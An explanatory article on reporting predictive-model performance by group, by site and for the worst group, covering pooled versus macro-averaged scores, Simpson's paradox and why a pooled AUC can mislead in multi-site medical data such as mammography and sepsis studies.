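# Reporting model performance by group, by site and for the worst group

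## What a single performance score leaves out

Disaggregated evaluation means scoring a predictive model separately for different groups of people and reporting each result. More commonly, developers report one score for everybody. They run the model on a test set, a collection of cases that they did not use in training and whose right answers they know, and the score sums up how well the outputs match those answers. In medicine, the test set might hold the records of a few thousand patients from a dozen hospitals, and the score might be the share of patients whom the model diagnosed correctly.

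A model that scores 90% may be right for about nine in ten patients at every hospital and in every group, or it may be right for nearly everyone except the patients of one hospital or the speakers of one language, for whom it is close to useless. Telling these cases apart requires separate scores for each hospital and group.

### Groups and sites

Here, a group is a set of test cases that share an attribute, such as sex, age band or language, or a combination of attributes (women over 70, for example). A site is the place or source the data came from, such as a hospital, scanner, country or dataset. Terms vary in the literature. Medical statisticians write about "centres" and "clusters", and machine-learning researchers use "domain" for both groups and sites.

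Sites need separate attention because people from the same site tend to resemble each other. Part of the reason is case mix, which is the make-up of the people tested, including their ages, how ill they are and how common the disease is among them. University hospitals, for example, may treat more patients with the disease in question than regional hospitals do, as Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) point out in *Calibration*. Measurement differs too, since laboratories use different test kits and two doctors may read the same ultrasound differently. Doctors' habits can also vary between sites.

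Bouwmeester, Twisk and colleagues (2013), in *Prediction models for clustered data*, tried to predict which of 1,642 surgical patients at one hospital in Utrecht would have nausea or vomiting after their operation. Habits and outcomes differed among the 19 anaesthesiologists who treated them. For the middle half of the anaesthesiologists, the share of patients with nausea or vomiting ran from 29% to 47%, and the share given an inhaled anaesthetic from 33% to 74%. Chance accounts for some of this, since the number of patients per anaesthesiologist ran from 1 to 460, but the differences in nausea were larger than chance alone would produce. Statisticians use the term clustering when patients of the same doctor or hospital resemble each other more than they resemble other patients. Because of clustering, a thousand patients from one hospital carry less information about how a model will do elsewhere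 than a thousand from a hundred hospitals.

### The basic measures

One example can define the most common measures. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applies ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant, to the records of 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. Someone must choose a threshold to turn the model's probabilities into decisions. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, ADNEX classed 578 women as high risk, of whom 414 had a malignant tumour, and 316 as low risk, of whom 296 did not.

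| Measure | Definition | In the ADNEX data |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all cases that the model classified correctly | (414 + 296) / 894 = 79% |
| Sensitivity | Share of people with the condition whom the model classed as high risk | 414 / 434 = 95% |
| Specificity | Share of people without the condition whom the model classed as low risk | 296 / 460 = 64% |
| AUC | Probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher model score than a randomly chosen negative case | 0.91 |
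| Calibration | How closely predicted risks match the frequencies observed | 434 cancers, where the predicted risks add up to about 353 |

Accuracy is the easiest of these measures to understand and to inflate. If 2% of patients have a disease, a model that classes everyone as low risk is 98% accurate but misses every patient who is ill. Sensitivity and specificity separate missed cases from false alarms, which is useful when one kind of error is worse than the other. For example, missing a cancer usually does more harm than operating too extensively on a benign tumour.

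The AUC, also called the AUROC or c-statistic, needs no threshold. If every woman with a malignant tumour is paired with every woman with a benign one, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the malignant case got the higher probability. For ADNEX, that is about 91% of 434 × 460 = 199,640 pairs. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC measures only ranking. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change the AUC, although the model would then advise against advanced surgery even for women at extremely high risk.

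Calibration is how closely a model's probabilities match the actual frequency of disease. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a risk of 10%, about 10 in 100 have the disease. ADNEX underestimated risk here, with 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied. The 2019 paper on calibration shows how much this can matter by comparing two models that predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, both tested on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUC than QRISK2-2011, 0.776 against 0.771. But it overestimated risk, and at the traditional threshold of 20% it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2-2011. A model fitted at a site where a disease is common may also overestimate risk at a site where it is rarer.

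### One score, an average of scores, or the lowest score

Researchers can compute any of these measures over everyone together or group by group. The pooled score covers all test cases together. The macro-average is the mean of the group (or site) scores, so each group or site counts equally regardless of how many people it contains. The worst-group score is the lowest score among the reported groups.

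Pooled accuracy, the macro-average across groups and the worst-group score can differ widely. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives the hypothetical example of a test set with 90 cases from group A and 10 from group B, and a system that gets every A case right and every B case wrong. The system's pooled accuracy is 90%, its macro-average is 50% and its worst-group score is zero.

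A reader deciding whether to use a model needs to know how well it performs on average, who is included in that average, how much its performance varies between groups or sites, and which group fares worst. No single score is the correct summary, because none covers all of this. A pooled score reported without a description of the test set gives the average but not who is included in it.

### How reporting by group became expected

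Face-recognition researchers were comparing results across demographic groups in the early 2000s, according to Barocas and colleagues. The practice spread slowly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had tested commercial face-recognition systems for decades and published aggregate error rates, but it did not break down its results by race, sex, age and country of birth until 2019.

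*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an outside audit, tested commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that classify a face as male or female. It used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, each labelled by skin type and perceived sex. Overall accuracy was between 87.9% and 93.7%, which a company could have presented as good enough for sale. Error rates were 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the portraits but at least 61% of each product's errors.

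Splitting the portraits by sex alone or by skin type alone would have revealed only part of this. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for women and 12.9% for darker-skinned people, but 20.8% for darker-skinned women. The existing test sets would not have helped much either. Darker-skinned women were 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a US government benchmark from 2015, so a failure on them would hardly have changed the overall figure.

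Gebru was also among the researchers who proposed making such breakdowns standard. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) suggested that every released model come with a model card, a one- or two-page document that gives its intended uses and its results by group and by combination of groups. They had a precedent in medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration has required since 1998 that clinical trials report results by groups such as age, race and gender. In proposing combinations of groups, they drew on a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Black women alleged that General Motors discriminated in hiring. The company had many female secretaries, all of them white, and many Black factory workers, all of them men. The judges reasoned that because it employed many women and many Black people, it could not be discriminating against Black women.

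Model cards concern what developers publish, but Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, also made the worst group a target of training. Ordinary training minimises a model's average error, while their method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), reduces the error of whichever group currently has the largest. For one of their datasets, Waterbirds, the researchers placed photographs of waterbirds and landbirds on water or land backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so a model that relies on the background does well on almost all the other images. Ordinary training produced 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst group. On celebrity portraits, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

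Group DRO alone did not reliably fix this, because the networks could already fit every group in the training data almost perfectly. When Sagawa and colleagues added a strong penalty that prevented such a close fit, average accuracy on Waterbirds was 96.6% and worst-group accuracy was 84.6%. Someone choosing between these two models by average accuracy would have picked the one that gets two in five of the worst group wrong.

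Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) then brought groups and sites together in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets drawn from different hospitals, countries, cameras or users. The headline score depends on the dataset. For satellite images it is the accuracy in the worst region, so a model with 55.3% accuracy on images from the Americas and 32.8% on images from Africa scores 32.8%. For product reviews it is the accuracy at the 10th percentile of users, so nine users in ten get at least that accuracy. For tumour detection, Koh and colleagues test the model on tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training data. Laboratories stain their slides differently, and earlier work suggests that staining is the main difference between hospitals in this kind of data.

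Medical statisticians had long analysed patients from many centres, mostly in separate journals and with separate terms. Bouwmeester and colleagues, for instance, scored their models within each anaesthesiologist's patients as well as over all patients. Van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, argued that when a model helps a centre decide whom to treat, comparisons between patients of the same centre matter most. Few people who build prediction models took this up. Wynants, Kent and colleagues (2019), in *Untapped potential of multicenter studies*, randomly sampled 50 multi-centre studies that had developed models for cardiovascular disease and found that 39 ignored the centres in the statistical analysis.

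Worst-group figures are still far from routine. In *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026) ask researchers who use language models in place of survey respondents to report them. *CIFA* (2026), an audit of face-analysis models, also argues for reporting them, using the example of a model that reaches 92.34% accuracy overall but 65.91% on its worst subgroup.

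### Exploratory and confirmatory evaluations

How far a reader can trust a breakdown depends partly on its purpose. Barocas and colleagues call an evaluation confirmatory if it aims to give conclusive evidence about a gap between groups. Like a scientific experiment, it starts from clearly stated hypotheses, and its design has to account for everything else that could affect performance, such as lighting and pose in photographs. Otherwise a difference in lighting may be mistaken for a difference between groups. Researchers have much more freedom in designing an exploratory evaluation, because it doesn't aim for conclusive evidence. They can look at many groups, follow up on anything that seems odd, and use the results to plan a confirmatory study.

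Barocas and colleagues regard most of the well-known disaggregated evaluations as exploratory, because confirmatory ones are so hard to design. They think confirmatory studies are most feasible with a small number of salient groups, in settings where few other factors affect performance.

In the audit of face classifiers, the portraits from European parliaments tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose than the African ones, so image quality might have explained part of the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the South African members alone, whose portraits had comparable resolution and whose skin types varied most. The gap remained, with error rates of 23.8% to 36.0% for darker-skinned women and at most 1.6% for lighter-skinned men. Image quality is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the analysis does not establish the cause. Buolamwini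 and Gebru leave open the possibility that darker skin is associated with facial shapes, or ways of presenting gender, that were rare in the training data.

Most tables of results by group are exploratory, even where the text around them sounds confirmatory. If an evaluator scores a model on forty groups and then picks out the lowest, that result should be checked on fresh data. It would be stronger evidence if the evaluator had named the group beforehand. Kutzner and colleagues ask researchers to define their groups before validation begins, and to derive them from the decision at stake instead of from the data.

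## Choosing the groups and how to weight them

A model's pooled accuracy is the chance that it is right about a case picked at random from the whole test set. Picking a hospital at random first, and then a patient within it, usually gives a different chance. Both figures may differ from the model's accuracy on the patients it is eventually used for.

Suppose a developer tests a model at three sites. Site A supplies 8,000 cases, and the model classifies 95% of them correctly. Site B supplies 1,500, with 85% correct, and site C supplies 500, with 60% correct. The model classifies 7,600 + 1,275 + 300 = 9,175 of the 10,000 cases correctly, so its pooled accuracy is 0.918. Its macro-average is (0.95 + 0.85 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.80, and its accuracy at the worst site is 0.60.

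### Whom the average describes

Both averages have the form S = Σ wᵢsᵢ, where sᵢ is the score at site i, wᵢ is that site's weight, and the weights add up to 1. In the table, nᵢ is the number of cases at site i, N is the total number of cases, and K is the number of sites.

| How the model does for | Weight on site i | In the three-site example |
|---|---|---|
| A random person in the test set | nᵢ / N | 0.918 |
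| A random site | 1 / K | 0.80 |
| A random person in a named target population | pᵢ, the share of that population at sites like i | 0.78, if the shares are 30%, 30% and 40% |

The same formulas work for groups, as long as each person belongs to exactly one. A 75-year-old woman belongs to both "women" and "over 70", so adding up those two groups would count her twice.

Weighting by person suits anyone who needs to estimate the total number of mistakes. A hospital chain that runs the model on the same mix of patients should expect about 825 errors in 10,000 cases, and only the pooled score gives that number. *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials*, a guide to trials that assign whole hospitals or schools to a treatment, expresses the same average as a weighted average of site results, with each site weighted by its size relative to the average site. Here site A has a weight of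 2.4 and site C has a weight of 0.15.

Weighting by site suits questions about sites. *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* (Kahan, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples. If a hospital-wide programme aims to reduce deaths, the average over patients is of most interest, because it gives the effect on the population. If a programme aims to stop doctors prescribing unnecessary antibiotics, the average over doctors may also be of interest, because it gives the effect on a doctor's habits. A hospital that took no part in the testing should expect something closer to 0.80 than to 0.918 if there is no reason to think it is more like A than like C, though three sites are too few for a reliable guess.

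The two averages differ only if site size and site score are correlated. The gap between them equals the covariance of size and score, divided by the average site size. Kahan and colleagues suggest several reasons why large and small sites might get different results, including staff experience and the kind of people they serve. Sites that perform well may also be better at recruiting patients.

Target-population weights are right when the test set's mix differs from the mix where the model will run. They require an estimate of the shares in that population and assume the score for each type of site carries over. The mix can change a model's rank considerably. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 votes from LMArena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two language models and pick the better one. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming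 and AI, so developers' questions weighed heavily in the overall ranking. One model, minimax-m1, was 19th overall and first in mathematics. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. Jung and colleagues built an interface in which users choose the categories and weights that match their own work and see how the ranking changes.

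Equal weights for groups can also express a view about who counts. *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (2021) weights each language in proportion to its number of speakers raised to an exponent between 0 and 1. An exponent of 1 counts every speaker equally, while 0 counts each of about 6,500 languages equally, however few people speak it. Values in between are compromises, and an exponent of one half would give 0.87 in the three-site example. *GlobalBench* (2023), a benchmark of language technology, reports results for both 0 and 1, so readers don't have to accept its designers' choice.

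### Weighting by size or equally

Equal weighting makes the result depend heavily on the smallest sites. Site C has 5% of the cases but accounts for about 84% of the sampling variance of the macro-average. If a fourth site joined with ten patients, one extra mistake there would lower the macro-average by 2.5 percentage points and the pooled accuracy by 0.01 points. The macro-average also depends on what counts as a site. If site C consisted of two clinics with equal accuracy and the developer listed them separately, the macro-average would fall from 0.80 to 0.75 even though the model's predictions stayed the same.

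Weighting by size avoids both problems, but it lets one large site dominate the result. If accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.40 at C and rose from 0.95 to 0.9625 at A, the pooled figure would not change. A table of each site's score and number of cases avoids the drawbacks of both weightings and lets readers apply whatever weights they need. An evaluator who also wants a headline figure can print both averages beside the table.

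Statistical software can also apply weights that nobody chose. Kahan and colleagues warn that two common methods for clustered data, mixed-effects models and some generalised estimating equations, weight sites by precision, so the result may answer neither the question about patients nor the one about sites. More data does not fix this. In the three-site example, weighting each site by the inverse of its sampling variance gives 0.940, higher than even the pooled accuracy. Accuracies near 1 vary less from sample to sample than accuracies near one half, so site A gets more weight because its accuracy is high as well as because it is large.

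In the consensus guideline *CRT-Estimands Framework*, Kahan, Bretz and colleagues (2026) ask people who run cluster trials to state how they weight individuals and clusters. They don't recommend one weighting over another, and they allow other schemes, such as equal weight for every month at every site. Model evaluators could also state their weights in one sentence.

### When pooled accuracy reverses a comparison

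If two models are tested on the same data and one is more accurate in every group, it is also more accurate overall. The difference in pooled accuracy is Σ (nᵢ / N)(yᵢ − xᵢ), where yᵢ and xᵢ are the better and worse model's accuracies in group i, and it is positive because every term is positive. The same is true of the macro-average or an average with any other fixed weights.

The guarantee disappears when the two models face different mixes of cases:

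| | Easy cases | Hard cases | Pooled accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 95% of 900 | 70% of 100 | 92.5% |
| Model Y | 97% of 100 | 75% of 900 | 77.2% |

Model Y beats Model X on both easy and hard cases, yet trails it by 15 points overall because most of Y's cases were hard. This is Simpson's paradox. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) defines a comparison as fair when both sides use identical weights, and points out that the paradox is then mathematically impossible. Scoring both models on the same mix of cases therefore avoids the paradox. With half easy and half hard cases, X gets 82.5% and Y gets 86%. On X's mix, Y would have scored 94.8%.

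Developers who compare published accuracies from different test sets run this risk, and so do hospitals that monitor one model over time. Suppose that accuracy at each of the three sites rises by one percentage point the following year, while the mix of cases shifts to 4,000 from A, 3,000 from B and 3,000 from C. Pooled accuracy falls from 0.918 to 0.825. Someone watching only pooled accuracy would look for a fault in the model, even though its accuracy had risen at every site.

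A shared test set gives less protection for measures other than accuracy. One example is the positive predictive value, the share of a model's alarms that are correct. At one hospital, model X raises 10 alarms, of which 9 are correct, and model Y raises 90, of which 72 are correct. At another, X raises 90 with 45 correct, and Y raises 10 with 4 correct. X has the higher value at both hospitals (90% against 80%, and 50% against 40%), but pooled over the two it has 54% and Y has 76%. The patients are the same for both models, but the pooled value weights each hospital by the number of alarms the model raises there. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) describes a related problem in language processing, where the model with the better average of per-sample scores can do worse when the same measure is computed once over the whole dataset. Pooling further complicates the AUC by comparing patients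 from different sites with each other.

### Predictions, patients and sites

A single patient at a site may receive hundreds of predictions. An evaluator who treats every prediction as a case gives more weight to patients with long stays. To count patients equally, the evaluator can weight each prediction by 1/m, where m is the patient's number of predictions, or reduce each patient's predictions to one score. How the evaluator picks that score can change the result considerably.

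Tuttle, Maas and colleagues compared the two levels on the same data in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). They studied version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, which is part of a widely used medical-records system and updates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, occurred in 1,049 of 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals.

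The patient-level analysis used one score per stay. For patients who developed sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for the others it was the highest score of the whole stay. Every hour, the prediction-level analysis took the highest score of the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight.

| | One score per stay | Every hour |
|---|---|---|
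| AUC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Positive predictive value | 14.5% | about 4% |
| False alarms per true alarm | 6 | 24 |

Part of the gap arises because one analysis measures whether the model ever flags a patient before sepsis, while the other measures whether a given alarm means that sepsis is coming. But Tuttle and colleagues argue that the patient-level AUC is also too optimistic. Calculating it requires knowing when sepsis began, which no clinician knows at the time, and it leaves out earlier false alarms in patients who later developed sepsis. Patients without sepsis also had less time to trigger a false alarm, since their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

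The prediction-level figure is also imperfect because it depends on the choice of time windows, and it may be unusually low here. Tuttle and colleagues cite an earlier study of four hospital systems that found an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 per stay and 0.75 to 0.85 per prediction, using a 12-hour window. Still, a nurse who has to respond to each alarm experiences performance closer to the hourly figures. An AUC for a model that makes repeated predictions is hard to interpret unless the evaluator states whether it was calculated per stay or per prediction.

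### Errors that cancel

Pooled accuracy can hide a group on which the model fails if the other groups outnumber it, but every mistake still lowers the pooled figure. Overestimates and underestimates, however, can cancel completely when they are pooled. For example, a model that overestimates every woman's risk by five percentage points and underestimates every man's by the same amount will predict the right total number of cases in a test set that is half women.

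Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of research on representing differing human preferences, give a hypothetical example. Two equally large groups answer a question with two options. Option A is chosen by 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, but a model predicts 20% for the first and 80% for the second. Its prediction for the whole population is 50%, which is exactly right, so the distance between the predicted and actual distributions is zero. Within each group, however, the distance is 0.6, on a scale where 1 means no overlap. A language model that matches a national poll may therefore misrepresent every group in the country. For this reason, Kutzner and colleagues require predicted probabilities to be calibrated within each group as well as on average.

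Equal weights do not prevent cancellation, as *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) shows. This study of language models as stand-ins for human raters asked 23 models to rate how polite, intimate or offensive a text was, with and without an instruction to answer as a member of a certain demographic group. It scored the match with that group's real ratings from 0 to 1. To stop groups with many ratings from dominating, it averaged within each cell (one model, prompt set-up, task and group) and then gave every cell equal weight.

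For models trained to follow instructions, the demographic profile had almost no effect on average. The match improved for White people and for men but worsened for women and for Asian and Black people. The largest loss for a single attribute was 0.033, for Black raters. On offensiveness alone, the loss was 0.074 for Black raters and 0.087 for Black women. The harm was visible because averaging within cells first left a separate result for each group.

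### Fixing the groups in advance

*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, the consensus recommendations of the international STANDING Together project, asks evaluators to name in advance the groups that may be at risk of worse performance or harm. It suggests identifying them through published evidence, specialists in the field, people with relevant personal experience, and earlier tests. Evaluators should then compare each group with the overall result and with the other groups, and explain any group they lacked the data to test. They should look for problems in groups they had not named only after completing these steps.

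In draft guidance from January 2025, the US regulator of medical devices, the FDA, similarly asks companies to include a subgroup analysis plan in their study's statistical plan. The suggested subgroup variables include sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, site and equipment (such as the brand of camera). Where relevant, they also include the skill of the person using the device.

Age was an easy grouping to choose beforehand in the sepsis study, because sepsis was ten times as common among patients over 69 as among those under 34. The patient-level AUC was 0.86 overall but 0.75 for the over-69s. They accounted for 24% of hospital stays and 52% of sepsis cases, so the model ranked patients worst in the age group with most of the sepsis. Weighting by stays would understate how much that group matters to a hospital that wants to catch sepsis.

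### How finely to cut

Combinations of attributes can reveal failures that single attributes hide, as they did in Buolamwini and Gebru's audit of face classifiers, but the number of groups grows quickly. *Demographic subgroup-aware analysis of blood pressure predictive models* uses five age bands, four racial groups and two sexes, which make 11 groups by single attribute, 38 by pairs and 40 by all three. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for this kind of analysis, warns that some combinations will be very small.

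Even a large group can give an imprecise estimate of sensitivity, because sensitivity depends only on the people who have the condition, and they are often few. If 5% of the 500 patients at site C have the disease, splitting those 25 by sex and five age bands leaves two or three per group. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* analysed 45,602 women, but 25 of its 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 positive cases, even though most of these subgroups were defined by a single attribute. In the group screened on Siemens machines, which had 35 positive cases, sensitivity was 5.7 points lower with AI than with human readers, but the uncertainty ranged from 14.3 points lower to no difference.

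*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) likewise found that the chance of detecting a real difference dropped sharply as groups became more specific. It adds that the usual significance tests and confidence intervals are unreliable in very small groups. Occhipinti and colleagues stopped at two attributes because narrower profiles left too few raters to estimate what a group thinks.

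Coarser groups give steadier scores, but they can hide a failing subgroup just as the pooled score does. A reasonable compromise is to report performance for each attribute separately, add the few combinations that prior evidence or the decision at stake makes relevant, and set a minimum number of positive and negative cases per group before looking at the results. If a group falls short, the evaluator can merge it with one that is similar on medical or practical grounds. Merging groups because their scores look alike would let the results influence the choice of groups. If no merger makes sense, the group can stay in the table with its number of cases and a note that there were too few to score it.

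## Why a pooled AUC can exceed the AUC at every site

A pooled AUC can fall outside the range of the site AUCs. Pooled accuracy always lies between the lowest and highest site accuracies, because it is a weighted average of them. One model for detecting breast cancer had an AUC of 0.838 on American mammograms, 0.892 on British ones and 0.945 on the two sets combined. This can happen because the AUC is calculated from pairs of patients, and pooling adds pairs in which the two patients come from different sites.

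### Pairs within a site and pairs between sites

Each pair has one ill patient and one healthy patient, and a tie between their scores counts as half a correct ranking. Site i has dᵢ ill patients and hᵢ healthy ones, and the totals over all sites are D and H.

1. There are D × H pairs in all.
2. In dᵢ × hᵢ of them, both patients come from site i. The share of pairs that lie within one site is therefore λ = Σ dᵢhᵢ / (D × H).
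3. The remaining pairs, a share of 1 − λ, join patients from different sites.
4. Every pair is of one kind or the other, so the pooled AUC is the average over the two kinds, weighted by their shares:

Pooled AUC = λ × within-site AUC + (1 − λ) × between-site AUC

The within-site AUC is an average of the site AUCs, weighted by dᵢhᵢ, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. The between-site AUC is the share of cross-site pairs ranked in the right order, and the site AUCs do not limit how high it can be. A pooled AUC can exceed the AUC at every site only if the between-site AUC also does.

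Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, prove a finer version, with a separate AUC for each combination of the ill patient's site and the healthy patient's site. Their toy example has six cases in two clusters. In cluster 1, the positive cases score 0.9 and 0.8 and the negative case scores 0.4. In cluster 2, the positive case scores 0.6 and the negative cases score 0.7 and 0.3. Only one of the nine pairs is in the wrong order (0.6 against 0.7), so the pooled AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. That pair lies inside cluster 2, where the AUC is 0.5. All five pairs that join the two clusters are in the right order.

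In multi-site data, most pairs usually contain patients from different sites. With K sites of equal size and equal disease rates, λ is 1/K, so with ten sites, nine in ten pairs are cross-site. If the sites are equal in size but have different disease rates, λ is even smaller.

### A score that depends only on the hospital

Suppose hospitals A and B each have 1,000 patients. The disease affects 50% of patients at A and 5% at B. A model scores patients by hospital alone, giving 0.5 to everyone at A and 0.05 to everyone at B.

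| Ill patient from | Healthy patient from | Pairs | Share in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 500 × 500 = 250,000 | 0.5 (all ties) |
| B | B | 50 × 950 = 47,500 | 0.5 (all ties) |
| A | B | 500 × 950 = 475,000 | 1 |
| B | A | 50 × 500 = 25,000 | 0 |

The AUC is 0.50 at each hospital but 0.78 over all 797,500 pairs. Only 37% of the pairs lie within one hospital. Of the rest, 95% are in the right order, because pairs with an ill patient from A and a healthy one from B are far more common than the reverse. If the two hospitals had the same disease rate, the two kinds of pair would be equally common and the pooled AUC would also be 0.50.

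Few developers would use the hospital's name as a predictor, but a model can often identify the source from the rest of the data. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) trained a model to tell which of three mammography collections an image came from. The model's average AUC was 0.9998, even though all the images had been preprocessed identically.

### The mammography study

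Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023), in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, named the problem the "AUC paradox". They trained a neural network on mammograms from a university hospital in St. Louis and from a UK National Health Service collection. The US test set had 102 cancers in 11,593 screening exams, a rate of 0.9%. The UK test set had 590 in 1,880, or 31.4%, because the collection contained a much higher share of cancers than ordinary screening finds.

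We can decompose the pooled AUC of 0.945 using these counts. Of the 692 × 12,781 = 8,844,452 pairs, 102 × 11,491 = 1,172,082 lie within the US data and 590 × 1,290 = 761,100 within the UK data, so λ is 22%. The within-country AUC, weighted by pairs, is 0.86. The cross-country AUC must therefore be (0.945 − 0.22 × 0.86) / 0.78, or about 0.97.

About 98% of the cross-country pairs set a British cancer against a healthy American exam, so a model that gives British images higher scores, whether or not they show cancer, gets most of these pairs right. The model in this study benefited in this way. A separate network could tell the two countries' images apart with an AUC of 0.954, so the images contained enough information to identify the country. Tsue and colleagues also found that the model's AUC was 0.367 higher for British cancers against healthy American exams than for American cancers against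 healthy British ones.

They then retrained the model, drawing cancers and healthy exams equally from both countries, so that the country no longer helped to predict cancer. This cut the gap from 0.367 to 0.092. For a third version, they also excluded diagnostic exams, which doctors order to investigate a suspected problem, leaving only screening exams. The last column below can be calculated from the other columns and the case counts.

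| Training data | US AUC | UK AUC | Pooled AUC | Between-country AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.838 | 0.892 | 0.945 | 0.97 |
| Balanced by country | 0.861 | 0.918 | 0.920 | 0.93 |
| Balanced, screening exams only | 0.882 | 0.919 | 0.905 | 0.91 |

Each change raised the AUC in both countries and lowered the pooled AUC. A developer who chose by the pooled AUC would have picked the model that was worst in both countries. The fall in the pooled AUC is much clearer than the gains in the US, which are uncertain because the test set had only 102 American cancers and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.792 to 0.878 for the original model and 0.844 to 0.912 for the last one).

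The paradox can occur within a single site. On the US data alone, the balanced model had an AUC of 0.861 on screening exams, 0.862 on diagnostic exams and 0.903 on the two combined. Cancer was about eleven times as common in diagnostic exams, and the model tended to give them higher scores. Any attribute linked to both the disease and the score can have this effect.

Comparing patients within a site does not remove every shortcut. Tsue and colleagues trained a model on only the text markers at the edge of each image, with the breast blanked out. The model reached an AUC of 0.691 within the US data, where cancer was twice as common in images without markers.

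### When pooling lowers the AUC

The pooled AUC can also be lower than the AUC at every site. Tsue and colleagues worked out when this happens for two sites with the same AUC. They assumed that scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, that ill patients score a points higher on average than healthy ones, and that every score at one site is raised by m points. The AUC at each site is then Φ(a/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It doesn't depend on m, since raising every score at a site by the same amount leaves the patients' order unchanged. In cross-site pairs, the AUC is Φ((a + m)/√2) when the ill patient is at the raised site and Φ((a − m)/√2) when the healthy patient is.

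For a site AUC of 0.80 and a shift of one point, these come to 0.94 and 0.55. The pooled AUC depends on how common each kind of pair is. With 1,000 patients at each hospital, the formula gives:

| Disease rates at A and B | Hospital with raised scores | AUC at each hospital | Pooled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 5% | A | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 50% and 50% | A | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 50% and 5% | B | 0.80 | 0.66 |

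Pooling can still distort the AUC when disease rates are equal across sites. The shift lowers the AUC more in one direction (0.25) than it raises it in the other (0.14), because no AUC can exceed 1. Tsue and colleagues suggest that trials that rely on a combined AUC should consider balancing the disease rate across sites. In their simulations, balancing kept the combined AUC close to the site AUC when the shift was small, but made it too low when the shift was large.

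A statistical account of blood and urine tests separates the causes. Meisner, Parikh and Kerr (2017), in *Biomarker Combinations for Diagnosis and Prognosis in Multicenter Studies*, distinguish three roles that a medical centre can play:

- If centres differ only in how common the disease is, and ill patients have the same spread of test results everywhere, as do healthy ones, pooling leaves the AUC unchanged.
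- If centres differ only in their measurements, for instance because they store samples differently, pooling lowers the AUC.
- If they differ in both, pooling can raise or lower it, depending on whether the centres with more disease also have the higher readings.

A developer rarely knows in advance which of these applies, so the direction of the error is hard to guess without calculating the site AUCs.

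### Recent cases in medicine and science

A study of covid-19 deaths in Brazil shows how much a patient's hospital alone can contribute to a pooled AUC. Magalhães and Chiavegatto Filho (2026), in *Predictive divergence in machine learning models for clinical mortality risk*, analysed 4,377 patients at five hospitals, where death rates ranged from 7% to 61%. A random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, had an AUC of 0.86 on the combined data. Random forests trained separately at each hospital had AUCs of 0.69 to 0.89. The two lowest AUCs, 0.69 and 0.73, were at the two hospitals that together had 86% of the deaths.

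The comparison isn't clean, because the model trained on everyone had more training data than the five local ones. But we can also calculate from the patient counts that scoring each patient by their hospital's death rate, which ignores everything else about the patient, would give a pooled AUC of 0.76. This is higher than the random forests' AUC at either of the two hospitals with the most deaths.

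The same calculation applies outside medicine. *FREA* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise chemical reactions that would work in a laboratory. The 751 reactions came from four sources, and chemists judged 85% of the reactions from one source feasible but only 11% of those from another. A score that depends only on the source would have a pooled AUC of 0.82, while the best real model had an average AUC of 0.75 within the four sources. Yu and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting results for each source separately and taking their macro-average.

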